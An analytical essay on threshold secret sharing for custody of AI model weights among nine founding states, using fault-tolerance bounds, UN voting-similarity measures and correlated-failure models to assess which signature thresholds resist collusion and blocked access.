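Attackers can exploit time limits. Castro and Liskov warn that an attacker can delay honest computers until the others label them faulty and exclude them, which is generally easier than taking control of one. If a custody agreement expelled any founder that missed a 24-hour deadline, an attacker could get three honest founders expelled by cutting them off for a day. The two hostile founders would then be in a group of six, which is too small to satisfy n ≥ 3f + 1.

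Castro and Liskov's protocol uses time limits only to keep the service from stalling. A long delay can postpone a decision but cannot make honest computers accept contradictory ones. The protocol still has to assume some limit on delays, because no protocol can guarantee agreement if computers may fail and delays have no limit. A custody agreement could likewise use a deadline to determine when a request has failed, but a holder that misses it should not lose its share or be counted as consenting.

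States may have an easier problem than computers here, because a vote on a new list of holders can usually wait a week, and few outages last that long. If the founders can rely on such a deadline and sign their messages, the bound is lower. Lamport's note gives 2f + 1 processors as enough when they use digital signatures. Political delay is harder for governments to handle, because a cabinet that is still deliberating looks the same from outside as one that has decided to stall, and engineers can't determine how long a cabinet should take.

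### Unlocking the weights needs less agreement

If two groups of holders unlock the same file on the same day, they recover the same key without interfering with each other. The groups do not need to overlap, so the earlier bound of n ≥ 2f + 1 is enough. With two hostile founders out of nine, any threshold from three to seven works.

The designers of agreement protocols were mostly solving a different problem from weight custody. In Castro and Liskov's system, every computer holds the service's data in readable form, so a single faulty one can leak it. Malkhi and Reiter mention an earlier design by Herlihy and Tygar that is closer to custody, in which servers store encrypted data and split the key by threshold secret sharing. Clients of that system also write new data, so quorums have to overlap for a reader to find the latest version. A finished model's weights do not change, so this reason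 for overlap does not apply to them.

Overlap matters again when carrying out one order would make another impossible or dangerous, as in the dispute over two lists of holders. Any m holders can issue new shares of the same key to a new set of states, which is called *resharing*. Under a 5-of-9 threshold, the double-dealing ninth founder could help one group reshare to list A and the other to list B. Each set of states could then unlock the weights on its own, even though eight of the nine founders had acted in good faith. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, at least three founders would have to take part in both resharings. The founders could require more signatures for resharing than for unlocking, but they would have to rely on honest holders to follow that rule, because any m shares are enough to create new ones.

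A release order can also conflict with an order to destroy the key. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, the key is gone once four founders have erased their shares, since only five remain. But if the agreement let four founders carry out a destruction order and one of them only pretended to erase its share, six shares would still exist, and their holders could unlock a model that the other three founders believed was gone. To guard against two hostile founders, the release and destruction quorums must add up to at least n + f + 1, or 12, so a release quorum of six requires a destruction quorum of at least six. If two of those six secretly keep their shares, the four real erasures still leave only five. Four founders could still destroy the key without an order by erasing their shares.

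### False shares

In the toy scheme described earlier, any two of holders 1, 2 and 3 recover a key of 7 from their shares of 12, 4 and 9. Suppose holder 2 is hostile and submits 5 instead of 4. Holders 1 and 3 still get 7, but holders 1 and 2 get 6, and holders 2 and 3 get 10. These results don't show which pair is right. Adding a fourth holder with the true share f(4) = 1 identifies 7 as the correct key, because the line for a key of 7 passes through three of the four points, and no other line passes through more than two.

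In general, if e of the submitted shares are false and nobody knows which, recovery needs m + 2e shares. Cevallos, Fehr and colleagues explain why in *Unconditionally-Secure Robust Secret Sharing with Compact Shares*. If two curves each fit all but e of the m + 2e shares, they agree at m or more points, and because m points determine the curve, they are the same curve. Reed–Solomon codes, which add redundancy to data so that a receiver can correct errors, use the same principle. *On sharing secrets and Reed-Solomon codes* explains that these codes' decoding algorithms also extend Shamir's method.

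With a 6-of-9 threshold, correcting one false share takes eight shares, and correcting two would take ten, more than the nine that exist. If the holders can identify the false shares, they can discard them and need only m + e shares, where e is the number of false ones. Seven shares are then enough if one is false, and nine if three are.

The 3f + 1 bound also arises when false shares can't be told from true ones. If f holders may lie, keeping the key from them requires a threshold of at least f + 1, and correcting their f false shares takes another 2f shares. Shamir's scheme by itself therefore withstands f liars only if f is less than a third of n. Cevallos and colleagues show that adding authentication tags to the shares raises this limit to just under half, with a tiny chance of failure. Publicly verifiable secret sharing lets outsiders check the shares too.

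Custodians of model weights can also use a cruder test, since a wrong key turns the file into gibberish. They can try each group of six among the shares they have received, at most 84 combinations, until one decrypts a sample of the file. The running time is negligible with nine holders, though Cevallos and colleagues object to such searches because it grows exponentially with the number of holders. Recovery by this method needs only m + e shares, even if nobody has identified the false ones.

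### How far the two-thirds rule applies

This table gives the largest number of hostile founders each threshold can tolerate, assuming the other founders are honest and eventually respond. The last two columns assume an asynchronous network.

| Threshold | Unlocking, false shares identifiable | Unlocking, false shares unmarked | Conflicting orders, signed records | Conflicting orders, unsigned records |
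|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 of 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 of 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 of 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For signed orders that may conflict, no threshold tolerates more than two hostile founders, and six is the lowest that tolerates two. This is a good argument for requiring six signatures to change the list of holders or destroy the key. However, MacAskill's proposal applies the two-thirds threshold to decryption, which this argument does not support. If hostile founders may do anything, a threshold of five protects unlocking against more of them than six does. Choosing six for decryption requires a different reason, such as a judgment that an improper release would be hundreds of times worse than a refusal.

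Even for conflicting orders, two thirds is the right fraction only if the group wants to tolerate the largest possible number of hostile members. With 36 holders, that number is 11 and the smallest sufficient quorum is 24, which is two thirds. If only two of the 36 are likely to be hostile, a quorum of 20 is enough.

The theory takes as given f, the maximum number of members that can fail, but the founders would have to estimate it. Castro and Liskov assume that computers fail independently, and recommend making this more plausible by giving each one different software, a different root password and a different administrator. Allied governments cannot be made independent in that way. Malkhi and Reiter's version does not require independence, because it replaces f with a list of the groups that might fail together. To use it, someone would first have to work out which of the nine founders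 might fail together.

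## Measuring how closely states' choices move together

There is no long record of the nine founders deciding whether to unlock something, which would be the ideal evidence of which founders might fail together. The largest public substitute is the voting record of the UN General Assembly, where 193 states can vote yes, vote no or abstain on the same texts. Coggins, Hong and Morse (2025), in *Two Ways Trump May Attack the UN*, count about 90 roll calls a year. Political scientists routinely use these votes to measure how similar two governments' foreign policies are, though they disagree about how to calculate this.

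### Scoring a pair of states

*Raw agreement* is the share of votes on which two states voted the same way. The US State Department sends Congress a refined version of this measure each year. In its *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024*, a country earns one point for voting as the United States did, half a point if either country abstained or the country being scored was absent, and no points for an opposite vote. The country's score is its total points divided by the number of votes.

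The *S score*, which Signorino and Ritter proposed in 1999, became the standard measure in academic work. Count a yes as 1, an abstention as ½ and a no as 0. If xᵢ and yᵢ are two states' votes on resolution i, and there are N resolutions, then

S = 1 − 2 · Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / N

S runs from −1 for states that always oppose each other to 1 for states with identical records. Absences aside, it is the State Department's agreement percentage on a different scale, so 75% agreement is an S of 0.5.

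Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance*, objects that S takes no account of how much two states would agree by chance. If both vote yes nine times in ten for unrelated reasons, they will agree on 82% of votes. He recommends measures of the form

1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed share of disagreements and Dₑ is the share to expect if the two states voted independently. Suppose one state votes yes on a fraction u of resolutions and the other on a fraction v, with no abstentions. *Cohen's κ* uses each state's own rate, so Dₑ = u(1 − v) + v(1 − u). *Scott's π* gives both states their average rate, ū, so Dₑ = 2ū(1 − ū).

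The correction can reverse a ranking. Here are four invented states voting on ten resolutions:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N |
| B | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | Y |
| C | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | N | N |
| D | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | N | Y | Y |

| Pair | Raw agreement | S | π | κ |
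|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | 0.60 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| C and D | 70% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

A and B are the closer pair by raw agreement and S, but C and D are closer by π and κ, which put A and B's agreement slightly below what chance would predict. If these were votes on unlocking a model, π and κ would be more useful, because A and B each refused once, on different occasions, while C and D refused together three times. When two states vote yes equally often, π and κ both equal the ordinary correlation between their votes, which is close to what a custodian needs to know.

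The choice between π and κ matters for any pair that includes the United States, which voted against 54% of the recorded resolutions in 2024, compared with 8% for the average member. κ discounts such a gap as a difference in habit. Häge considers that reasonable for alliances, which require resources, so a small state may have few of them whatever its views. But voting no takes no more resources than voting yes, so a state that often votes no probably disagrees with the resolutions. He therefore prefers π for UN votes. The published scores in *Chance-Corrected Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity (FPSIM Version 2) Data* stop at 2015, so the founders would have to calculate current ones from the roll calls.

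None of these measures can show which of two states moved when their score falls. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, instead estimate a position for each state, its *ideal point*, on a line that reflects attitudes toward the US-led liberal order. In an ordinal model of this kind, state i's inclination on resolution v is

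zᵢᵥ = βᵥθᵢ + εᵢᵥ

where θᵢ is the state's position that year, βᵥ is how sharply the resolution divides states along the line, and εᵢᵥ is noise. The state votes yes if z is below one cutoff, no if it is above a second, and abstains in between. Because the Assembly votes on many of the same texts every year, the model can hold those resolutions fixed and attribute a changed vote to the state that changed it.

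A single line has to represent every kind of disagreement, so Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, look for a second dimension. Gallop and Minhas, in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, criticize both S and ideal points for neglecting dependencies among more than two states. These dependencies matter for custody because blocking or misusing a quorum takes a group of founders rather than a pair.

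### The founders' votes in 2024

The table gives the State Department's counts for 95 recorded votes in 2024, the last year before US voting changed sharply. The last column converts the department's percentages to S. The last four states listed are not founders.

| State | Same as US | Opposite | Half points | Agreement | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 64 | 13 | 18 | 77% | 0.54 |
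| Canada | 58 | 12 | 25 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Australia | 58 | 16 | 21 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Germany | 56 | 15 | 24 | 72% | 0.43 |
| Netherlands | 55 | 16 | 24 | 71% | 0.41 |
| South Korea | 57 | 19 | 19 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Japan | 50 | 20 | 25 | 66% | 0.32 |
| New Zealand | 50 | 27 | 18 | 62% | 0.24 |
| France | 57 | 15 | 23 | 72% | 0.44 |
| India | 23 | 42 | 30 | 40% | −0.20 |
| Brazil | 23 | 50 | 22 | 36% | −0.28 |
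| China | 17 | 52 | 26 | 32% | −0.37 |

The founders are far closer to the United States than India, Brazil or China are, but France is as close as Australia. New Zealand, despite belonging to the Five Eyes, is further from the United States than Japan or South Korea is.

These figures cover only eight of the 36 pairs among nine founders. Two states that each agree with the United States on 70% of votes could agree with each other on anywhere from 40% of votes, if they never dissent on the same resolution, to all of them, if they always do. The table therefore cannot show how likely the other founders are to act together without the United States.

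The percentages also change from year to year. In Jewish Virtual Library's compilation of figures for earlier years, agreement with the United States rose by 9 to 13 points between 2020 and 2021 for all six founders that belong to the UN's Western group (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands). A change in US foreign policy is a more likely cause than simultaneous changes by all six governments, since the US presidency passed from Donald Trump to Joe Biden in January 2021.

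### The United States moves away in 2025

After Trump returned to office, agreement rates fell again, and *The Guardian* interpreted the fall as the world moving closer to China. Voeten disputes this in Good Authority's *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S* (2026). He compared votes on resolutions that came up in both 2024 and 2025. The United States switched its vote on 12 of them, more than in any previous year, while 104 countries, including its main allies, switched on none.

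The sample of votes changed too. News Arena's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026) cites a Japanese broadcaster's count of 187 resolutions that passed by recorded vote in 2025. The United States opposed 170 of them and was the only country to oppose 43 of them. In 2024 it had opposed 51 of 95. Part of the increase came from votes that the United States demanded. The advocacy group C-Fam reports in *Trump Spoils the UN Party* that in one week of November, US diplomats forced votes on more than a dozen texts that usually pass without one.

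Forced votes can lower an agreement score even if no state changes its position. Suppose Australia and the United States had voted as they did on the 95 resolutions of 2024, and the United States had then demanded votes on 92 more texts that it alone opposed. Australia's agreement with the United States would have dropped from 72% to 37%.

The United States reversed its position in the UN votes on Ukraine of February 24, 2025. The General Assembly passed a Ukrainian text condemning Russian aggression by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions, and the United States voted against a Ukraine-backed resolution for the first time since the invasion began (Axios, *U.S. votes against UN resolution condemning Russia for Ukraine invasion*, 2025). Fortune (2025) describes this as a split between the United States and its European allies, and The Diplomat's *How Did Asian Countries Vote in the 2025 UN Resolution*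 (2025) finds that very few US allies in the Asia-Pacific followed the new American position. In the Security Council that day, the United Kingdom and France abstained on a US-led text calling for a swift end to the war.

Voting patterns on AI also vary. In 2024 the United States voted with large majorities for resolutions on military AI (159 to 2) and autonomous weapons (166 to 3). In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. The United Nations reports a vote of 117 to 2 with two abstentions, so 72 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, according to The Pioneer's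 *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

Nine months later most of the founders again sided with the United States. Russia introduced a draft on AI governance in one of the Assembly's committees, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The committee passed it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan all opposed or criticized the text, so at least eight founders were on the same side, but for different reasons. The United States complained that the draft favored particular technologies, the EU said that it prejudged a separate UN process, and Canada,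 speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. A roll call records all of these positions as agreement, although the different reasons could lead these states to vote differently on another text.

### Do votes predict decisions that cost something?

Assembly resolutions are not binding, as Brangwin notes in *UN voting patterns reflect the changing geopolitical landscape*, so a government can vote for one without having to do anything afterwards. The State Department cautions that its figures do not indicate support for US policies in other bodies or in bilateral dealings.

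Recorded votes are also an unrepresentative sample of the Assembly's decisions. In 2024 the Assembly adopted 247 resolutions without a vote and only 95 with one. Counting the 247 as agreement raises the United Kingdom's score with the United States from 77% to 94%, and China's from 32% to 81%. Neither method gives the true score, but *Consensus decisions and similarity measures in international organisations* argues that leaving out consensus decisions is misleading, especially in comparisons over time, because the proportion of decisions made by recorded vote keeps changing.

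About 16% of the recorded votes in 2024 concerned Israel, and many of those texts return every year. They do divide the founders. UN Watch's *2025 UNGA Resolutions on Israel vs. Rest of the World*, an advocacy group's tally, records Canada and Germany voting with the United States against one such text in November 2025, while Japan abstained. But a state's position on Israel is weak evidence of how it would vote on a request to decrypt an AI model. If a state repeats its vote when a resolution returns, the second vote also adds little new information, so the 95 roll calls provide far fewer than 95 independent tests.

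The war in Ukraine allows a rough comparison between states' votes and their willingness to take costly action. In March 2022, 141 states voted to condemn the invasion. All nine founders voted in favor and then imposed sanctions on Russia, but most of the 141, including Brazil, imposed none. The vote alone was therefore a poor guide to which states would accept the cost of sanctions.

Clingendael's *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026) examines votes on Ukraine and attendance at the 2024 peace summit in Bürgenstock, Switzerland. It reports that support for pro-Ukrainian resolutions fell from 141 states to 79 by December 2025. Some of that decline is probably due to differences in what the resolutions said. A resolution on human rights in occupied Ukraine drew only 81 votes in late 2024, but the one condemning Russian aggression drew 93 about two months later, even though the United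 States was now opposed.

Researchers have also correlated voting similarity with lending, trade and military disputes, but the results can depend on the formula used to measure similarity. Häge repeated a 2007 study of whether capitalism promotes peace and found that replacing S with a chance-corrected measure could lead to substantially different conclusions. These correlations are weak evidence that votes can predict whether governments would act together on a decision as consequential as releasing a model.

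Alliance treaties are stronger commitments than votes, and scholars used them first. Alliance data need the chance correction even more than voting data do, because most pairs of states have no alliance and S counts every state that neither is allied with as a point of similarity. Häge shows that S, applied to alliance data, rates the United Kingdom as more similar to China than to the United States throughout the Cold War. The chance-corrected measures π and κ remove this absurd result. Treaties also change slowly. The United States' alliances with European and Asian founders remained in force while its votes on Ukraine diverged from theirs.

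Forethought's criteria for founders are intelligence sharing and chip supply, which are closer to what a holder would do than votes or treaties are. An intelligence partner has to protect another state's secrets, and a state that restricts exports of chipmaking equipment gives up sales. New Zealand's low voting score and its place in Five Eyes suggest that such cooperation measures something different from UN votes. However, governments don't publish a list of intelligence exchanges from which to calculate a score. Close cooperation also has a drawback for a threshold, because agencies that already exchange secrets every day would find it easier to arrange an improper release without the other founders noticing.

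### Shared preferences and pressure

Two states can make the same choice because they want the same thing or because one fears the other. For example, Japan and the Netherlands both restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023, after the United States had done so and pressed them to follow. Their own security concerns may have played a part, but the matching rules cannot show how much.

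UN votes contain clearer cases. In December 2017 the General Assembly rebuked the United States for recognizing Jerusalem as Israel's capital. Before the vote, Trump threatened to cut aid to states that supported the resolution, and the US ambassador wrote to most delegations that she would be "taking names". Coggins and colleagues attribute many changed votes to this pressure. The resolution passed 128 to 9, but 35 states abstained and 21 did not vote. Not voting can be a discreet way to avoid offending either side, and 16 states did not vote on the Ukraine resolution of February 2025. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Power politics and the fear factor* argues that fear of American retaliation led some governments to abandon their earlier positions on Ukraine.

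When a powerful state reverses its position, other states' responses can help show whether they had agreed with it out of fear or by preference. If allies had agreed with the United States on Ukraine out of fear, they should have followed when it reversed its position in February 2025. Most did not, despite what the NZ Herald calls heavy diplomatic pressure, so their earlier agreement on Ukraine probably reflected their own preferences.

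That result may not apply to custody. A government risks little by voting for a nonbinding resolution, even when the vote annoys Washington, and because the vote is public, the government can win support at home for standing firm. Refusing a private request to contribute or withhold a share wins no such support, and the penalty could be much larger.

Similar preferences and pressure from a more powerful state would also cause different failures. Founders with similar preferences would tend to refuse the same requests, whoever made them. A founder under pressure might approve requests independently for years and then refuse one it supported, because the more powerful state wanted that request blocked. The founder's average agreement with that state would be of little use in predicting the refusal.

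## How blocs change the safety of a threshold

A founder that refuses under pressure is unlikely to refuse alone, because the same pressure usually reaches other founders. Suppose five founding states each have a 5% chance of refusing a request. If they decide independently, all five refuse about once in three million requests. If they always decide together, all five refuse once in twenty. The average number of refusals is the same in both cases, but in the second they all happen on the same requests.

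Collusion works the same way. A quorum with a sensible threshold fails only when an unusually large number of holders go wrong at once, and correlation makes this more common for both kinds of failure. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove a version of this for committees that approve or reject proposals. Correlation makes unanimity less effective at blocking bad proposals and permissive rules less effective at passing good ones. As the correlation approaches 1, every threshold gives the same result as a single voter.

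Correlation can also help when failure is already likely. If a request is so controversial that each of nine founders has a 40% chance of withholding, a 6-of-9 threshold fails 52% of the time when the founders decide independently, but 40% of the time when they always decide the same way.

### The largest bloc a threshold can survive

A bloc of b holders that always act together cannot release the weights alone if m ≥ b + 1, and cannot block alone if m ≤ n − b. Some m satisfies both conditions only if

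n ≥ 2b + 1

so no threshold can protect against a bloc that holds half the shares or more. This is the earlier bound for f hostile governments, with the whole bloc counted as hostile. As *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) notes, fault-tolerance guarantees rest on a limit to the number of faulty members, not on statistical independence. The formulas therefore survive correlation, but founders who assume independence will set f too low.

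Nuclear engineers look for blocs among machines. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls components a *common cause component group* when they have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they have the same manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

### The Five Eyes and the other four

In the nine-founder example, the Five Eyes partners hold five of the nine shares. The threshold must be at least six to stop them from releasing the weights on their own, and at most four to stop them from blocking a release, so no threshold can do both. With Forethought's threshold of six, the five partners need one more share to release the weights, and any four of them can block a release. The other four founders can also block a release, but only if all four refuse.

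If each group always acts as a unit, the choice of threshold hardly matters. At 5-of-9, the Five Eyes can release the weights or block their release on their own, so the other four have no influence. At any threshold from six to nine, both groups must agree to a release.

Nobody knows whether the Five Eyes would act as a unit, and New Zealand's UN votes suggest that they might not. But suppose they do, and that they refuse a given request together with a probability of 5%. Access then fails at least 5% of the time under a 6-of-9 threshold, however reliable the other four are. Suppose also that the five join an improper attempt together with a probability of 1%, and that each of the other four joins independently with a probability of 5%. The attempt succeeds if the five join and at least one other does too:

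0.01 × (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 0.19%

With nine independent founders, each with a 5% chance of colluding, the probability of improper release was about 1.2 in a million. The bloc raises that probability about 1,600-fold, even though each of its members is less likely to collude than before.

The next table extends the example to other thresholds. Each of the four outsiders withholds independently with a probability of 10%.

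| Threshold | Improper attempt succeeds | Authorized request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 1.05% | 0.26% |
| 4 of 9 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 5 of 9 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.19% | 5.0% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.014% | 5.4% |
| 8 of 9 | 4.8 in a million | 10% |
| 9 of 9 | 6 in 100 million | 38% |

Raising the threshold from five to six barely reduces access, because the bloc's refusals cause nearly all the failures at both thresholds. Raising it from six to seven also reduces access only slightly, and it makes improper release 13 times less likely. If an improper release is 1,000 times as bad as a denied request, eight of nine gives the smallest expected loss. If the founders had assumed independence with the same individual probabilities, they would have chosen five, and their expected loss would have been nearly a hundred times larger than with eight. Six is not the best choice for any ratio of the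 two losses.

The case for a threshold of eight depends on the other four founders staying independent. If they also act as a bloc, with the same 5% chance of collusion and 10% chance of withholding, every threshold from six to nine gives a 0.05% chance of improper release and a 14.5% chance of a failed request.

Li and Hai found a smaller effect from correlation when they tested similar calculations on 174,384 votes by 28 language models. Choosing a threshold by how harmful each of the two errors would be, rather than using a majority, accounted for 82% of the reduction in their committees' losses, with the other 18% coming from allowing for correlation. Doing so still changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. Correlation probably matters more for custody, because an improper release requires several rare decisions to coincide, whereas language models often make mistakes.

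### Blocs that sometimes split

Real allies agree more often than chance but not always. The *beta-binomial model* describes this with one extra number, the correlation ρ between any two holders' choices. On each occasion, circumstances set a common probability of joining, drawn at random from a beta distribution, and each holder then decides independently with that probability. If the distribution has parameters α and β, Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give

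p = α/(α + β) and ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

and the chance that exactly k of n holders join is

P(k) = (n choose k) · B(α + k, β + n − k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. They also derive the chance that another holder joins once k have joined and nobody has declined:

[p(1 − ρ) + kρ] / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If p = 5% and ρ = 0.2, then α = 0.2 and β = 3.8. The first founder has a 5% chance of joining the plot. If all earlier founders have joined, the chance is 24% for the second, 37% for the third, 46% for the fourth, 53% for the fifth and 58% for the sixth. A plotter who has recruited one founder is therefore much closer to a quorum than the independent model implies.

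This table applies the model to a 6-of-9 threshold, with p = 5% for collusion and q = 10% for withholding.

| Correlation | Effective number of holders | Improper attempt succeeds | Authorized request fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.2 in a million | 0.83% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.14% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.69% | 7.1% |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between founders makes improper release more than a thousand times as likely as when they are independent. Correlation also makes raising the threshold less effective. Going from six to seven made improper release about 45 times less likely with independent founders, but with a correlation of 0.2 it only reduces the chance from 0.69% to 0.28%, while failed requests rise from 7.1% to 12.8%.

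Reliability engineers have simpler models for machines that fail together. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen describe the *beta-factor model* of 1975, perhaps the most commonly used, in which a fixed fraction of each component's failures are shared by all components. If that fraction is 10% and each founder withholds 10% of the time, all nine founders withhold together on 1% of requests, and those requests fail at any threshold, even one of nine. At six of nine, about 1.6% of requests fail in total.

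In the *binomial failure rate model*, shocks arrive at random, and each shock makes each component fail with some probability. This is closer to a diplomatic crisis in which some allies yield to pressure and others do not. If a crisis accompanies 5% of requests and gives each founder a 50% chance of refusing, crises alone cause 3.7% of requests to fail with a six-of-nine threshold and 2.5% with a five-of-nine threshold. Lowering the threshold helps here, but not against a shock that stops everyone.

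### The effective number of holders

The second column of the table above gives the number of independent holders whose average choice would vary as much as that of the nine correlated ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it by adding up the variances and covariances of n yes-or-no choices. The variance of their average is p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, so the effective number is

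n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

However many holders join, this cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred states would amount to fewer than five.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven families that classified pairs of sentences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. These results are not evidence of how governments behave, but they show that counting members, or even families, is a poor way to measure independence.

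The effective number is a useful warning but not a basis for choosing m. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) points out that the outcome depends on how the correlated total crosses the threshold, not on the effective number. Two sets of nine holders show this, assuming that each bloc always acts as one and that separate blocs and single states are independent. One set has a bloc of five and four single states, and the other has blocs of four, three and two. In each set, ten of the 36 pairs always agree, so the average correlation and the effective number, 2.8, are the same. But if every bloc or single state has a 5% chance of colluding, a 5-of-9 threshold fails 5% of the time in the first set and 0.7% in the second. This follows from the bloc rule, since nine holders can withstand a bloc of four but not one of five.

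### How little the founders could learn about the correlation

Suppose two founders each refuse 10% of requests. Over 20 requests, the chance that they never both refuse the same one is 82% if their refusals are independent and 57% if the correlation is 0.2. Seeing no joint refusals in 20 requests would therefore barely distinguish the two cases, although the risk of improper release differs between them about 6,000-fold. Pooling data from all 36 pairs would help somewhat, but only by assuming that every pair is equally correlated.

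Collusion is even harder to measure, because the founders hope never to observe any. Ten years without collusion would be 90% likely if the Five Eyes had a 1% chance per year of colluding, and 99% likely if the chance were 0.1%, so such a record would barely help distinguish the two. Li and Hai could not estimate correlations for language models that approved or rejected nearly everything, and a founder that has never colluded poses the same problem. They also found that models' errors can be more closely correlated on good cases than on bad ones, or the reverse. Even a good estimate of how often founders refuse together might therefore be little help in predicting how often they would collude.

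A further problem arises if the founders disagree about which refusals were legitimate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) studies repeated ratings of items whose correct label is unknown. When the correlation between ratings is also unknown, at least four ratings per item are needed to determine the error rates. Four are not always enough, but five almost always are. Nine founders would give enough answers per request, but probably far fewer in total than the 52,500 ratings used in the paper.

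Engineers have better data and still rely partly on judgment. *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, by Nath, Yu and colleagues, used records of real failures. For safety equipment, Rausand and Lundteigen list expert judgment and checklists alongside operating data as ways to set the beta factor. One checklist from 1987 scores features such as separation, similarity and training, and gives beta factors between 0.1% and 30%. The shock model needs a count of all shocks, including those that caused no failure, so the founders would have to record even the crises in which they still cooperated. Since no available evidence can estimate the correlation to within a factor of two, the founders would do better to compare thresholds over a range of correlations and check the bloc rule for every alliance they consider plausible.

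### Choosing holders for diversity

The bloc rule is easier to satisfy with more states outside the largest bloc. If the Five Eyes keep five shares, there must be at least 11 holders, and with 11 the threshold must be six. Replacing one Five Eyes member with an outsider leaves a bloc of four, which a 5-of-9 threshold can withstand.

States outside the alliance may, however, be less reliable contributors. A rival might refuse requests to gain leverage or because it dislikes the other founders. The next table shows the effect of this, using the earlier probabilities. Newcomers have a 5% chance of colluding, like the other outsiders, and refuse requests either 10% or 50% of the time.

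| Holders | Threshold | Improper attempt succeeds | Request fails, newcomers withhold 10% | Request fails, newcomers withhold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original nine | 6 of 9 | 0.19% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| One Five Eyes member replaced | 5 of 9 | 0.23% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Two outsiders added | 6 of 11 | 0.26% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Four outsiders added | 7 of 13 | 0.057% | 0.93% | 3.9% |

Unreliability alone is a weak reason to exclude a rival. Even newcomers that refuse half of all requests improve access, because they sometimes supply the shares needed when the Five Eyes refuse together. With four such newcomers and a threshold of seven, both risks are lower than in the original example.

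A greater willingness to collude is a stronger reason. If each of the four newcomers had a 20% chance of joining an improper attempt by the Five Eyes, the chance of success at 7-of-13 would be 0.26%, higher than with the original nine. A rival government is perhaps the least likely to join, but the plotters could use a poorly secured share as well as a willing partner's. Forethought's proposal lists harder information security as a drawback of involving more actors. It also favors a coalition of democracies over a UN-led project, partly to avoid concessions to authoritarian countries. MacAskill argues that such a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member will fear being disempowered by the others and demand checks. His argument concerns the members' motives and does not show that their decisions would be independent.

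Diversity among custodians helps only if it makes their failures more independent. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together, and concludes that designers must measure diversity rather than assume it. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product labels, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. A judge from a new family therefore added more independence than another from a family already on the panel, but its errors were still far from independent of the others'. France is outside the Five Eyes, but its UN votes suggest that it might add less independence than its non-membership implies.

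### Alliances that change after the founders set the threshold

A threshold that suits today's alliances can fail when one state changes sides. Suppose the founders replace one Five Eyes member with a state outside the bloc and adopt 5-of-9. The four remaining members can neither release the weights nor block a release on their own, but if any other founder joins them, the five can do both. To prevent this when a bloc of b members might gain g more, the founders need n ≥ 2(b + g) + 1 holders. For all of the Five Eyes and one possible recruit, that means 13 holders and a threshold of seven.

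Blocs can also form in ways the founders did not plan for. Forethought's proposal suggests that a small group of other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, to act as a more meaningful check on American power. If all eight other founders kept voting together afterwards, they could release the weights without the United States and also refuse any request it made. No threshold for nine equal holders could prevent both. The four Five Eyes members in that coalition would then belong to two overlapping blocs, and might side with either depending on the request. The 2025 votes on Ukraine showed that a familiar bloc can split on a major question while remaining an alliance.

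Resharing would let the founders change the holders or the threshold later, but at least m holders must cooperate. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, the Five Eyes could block a change intended to reduce their power, and the other four holders could do the same if they acted together. The founders therefore need to allow for shifts in alliances when they first choose m and n, before any bloc can veto a change.

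## Weighted shares, vetoes and quotas by bloc

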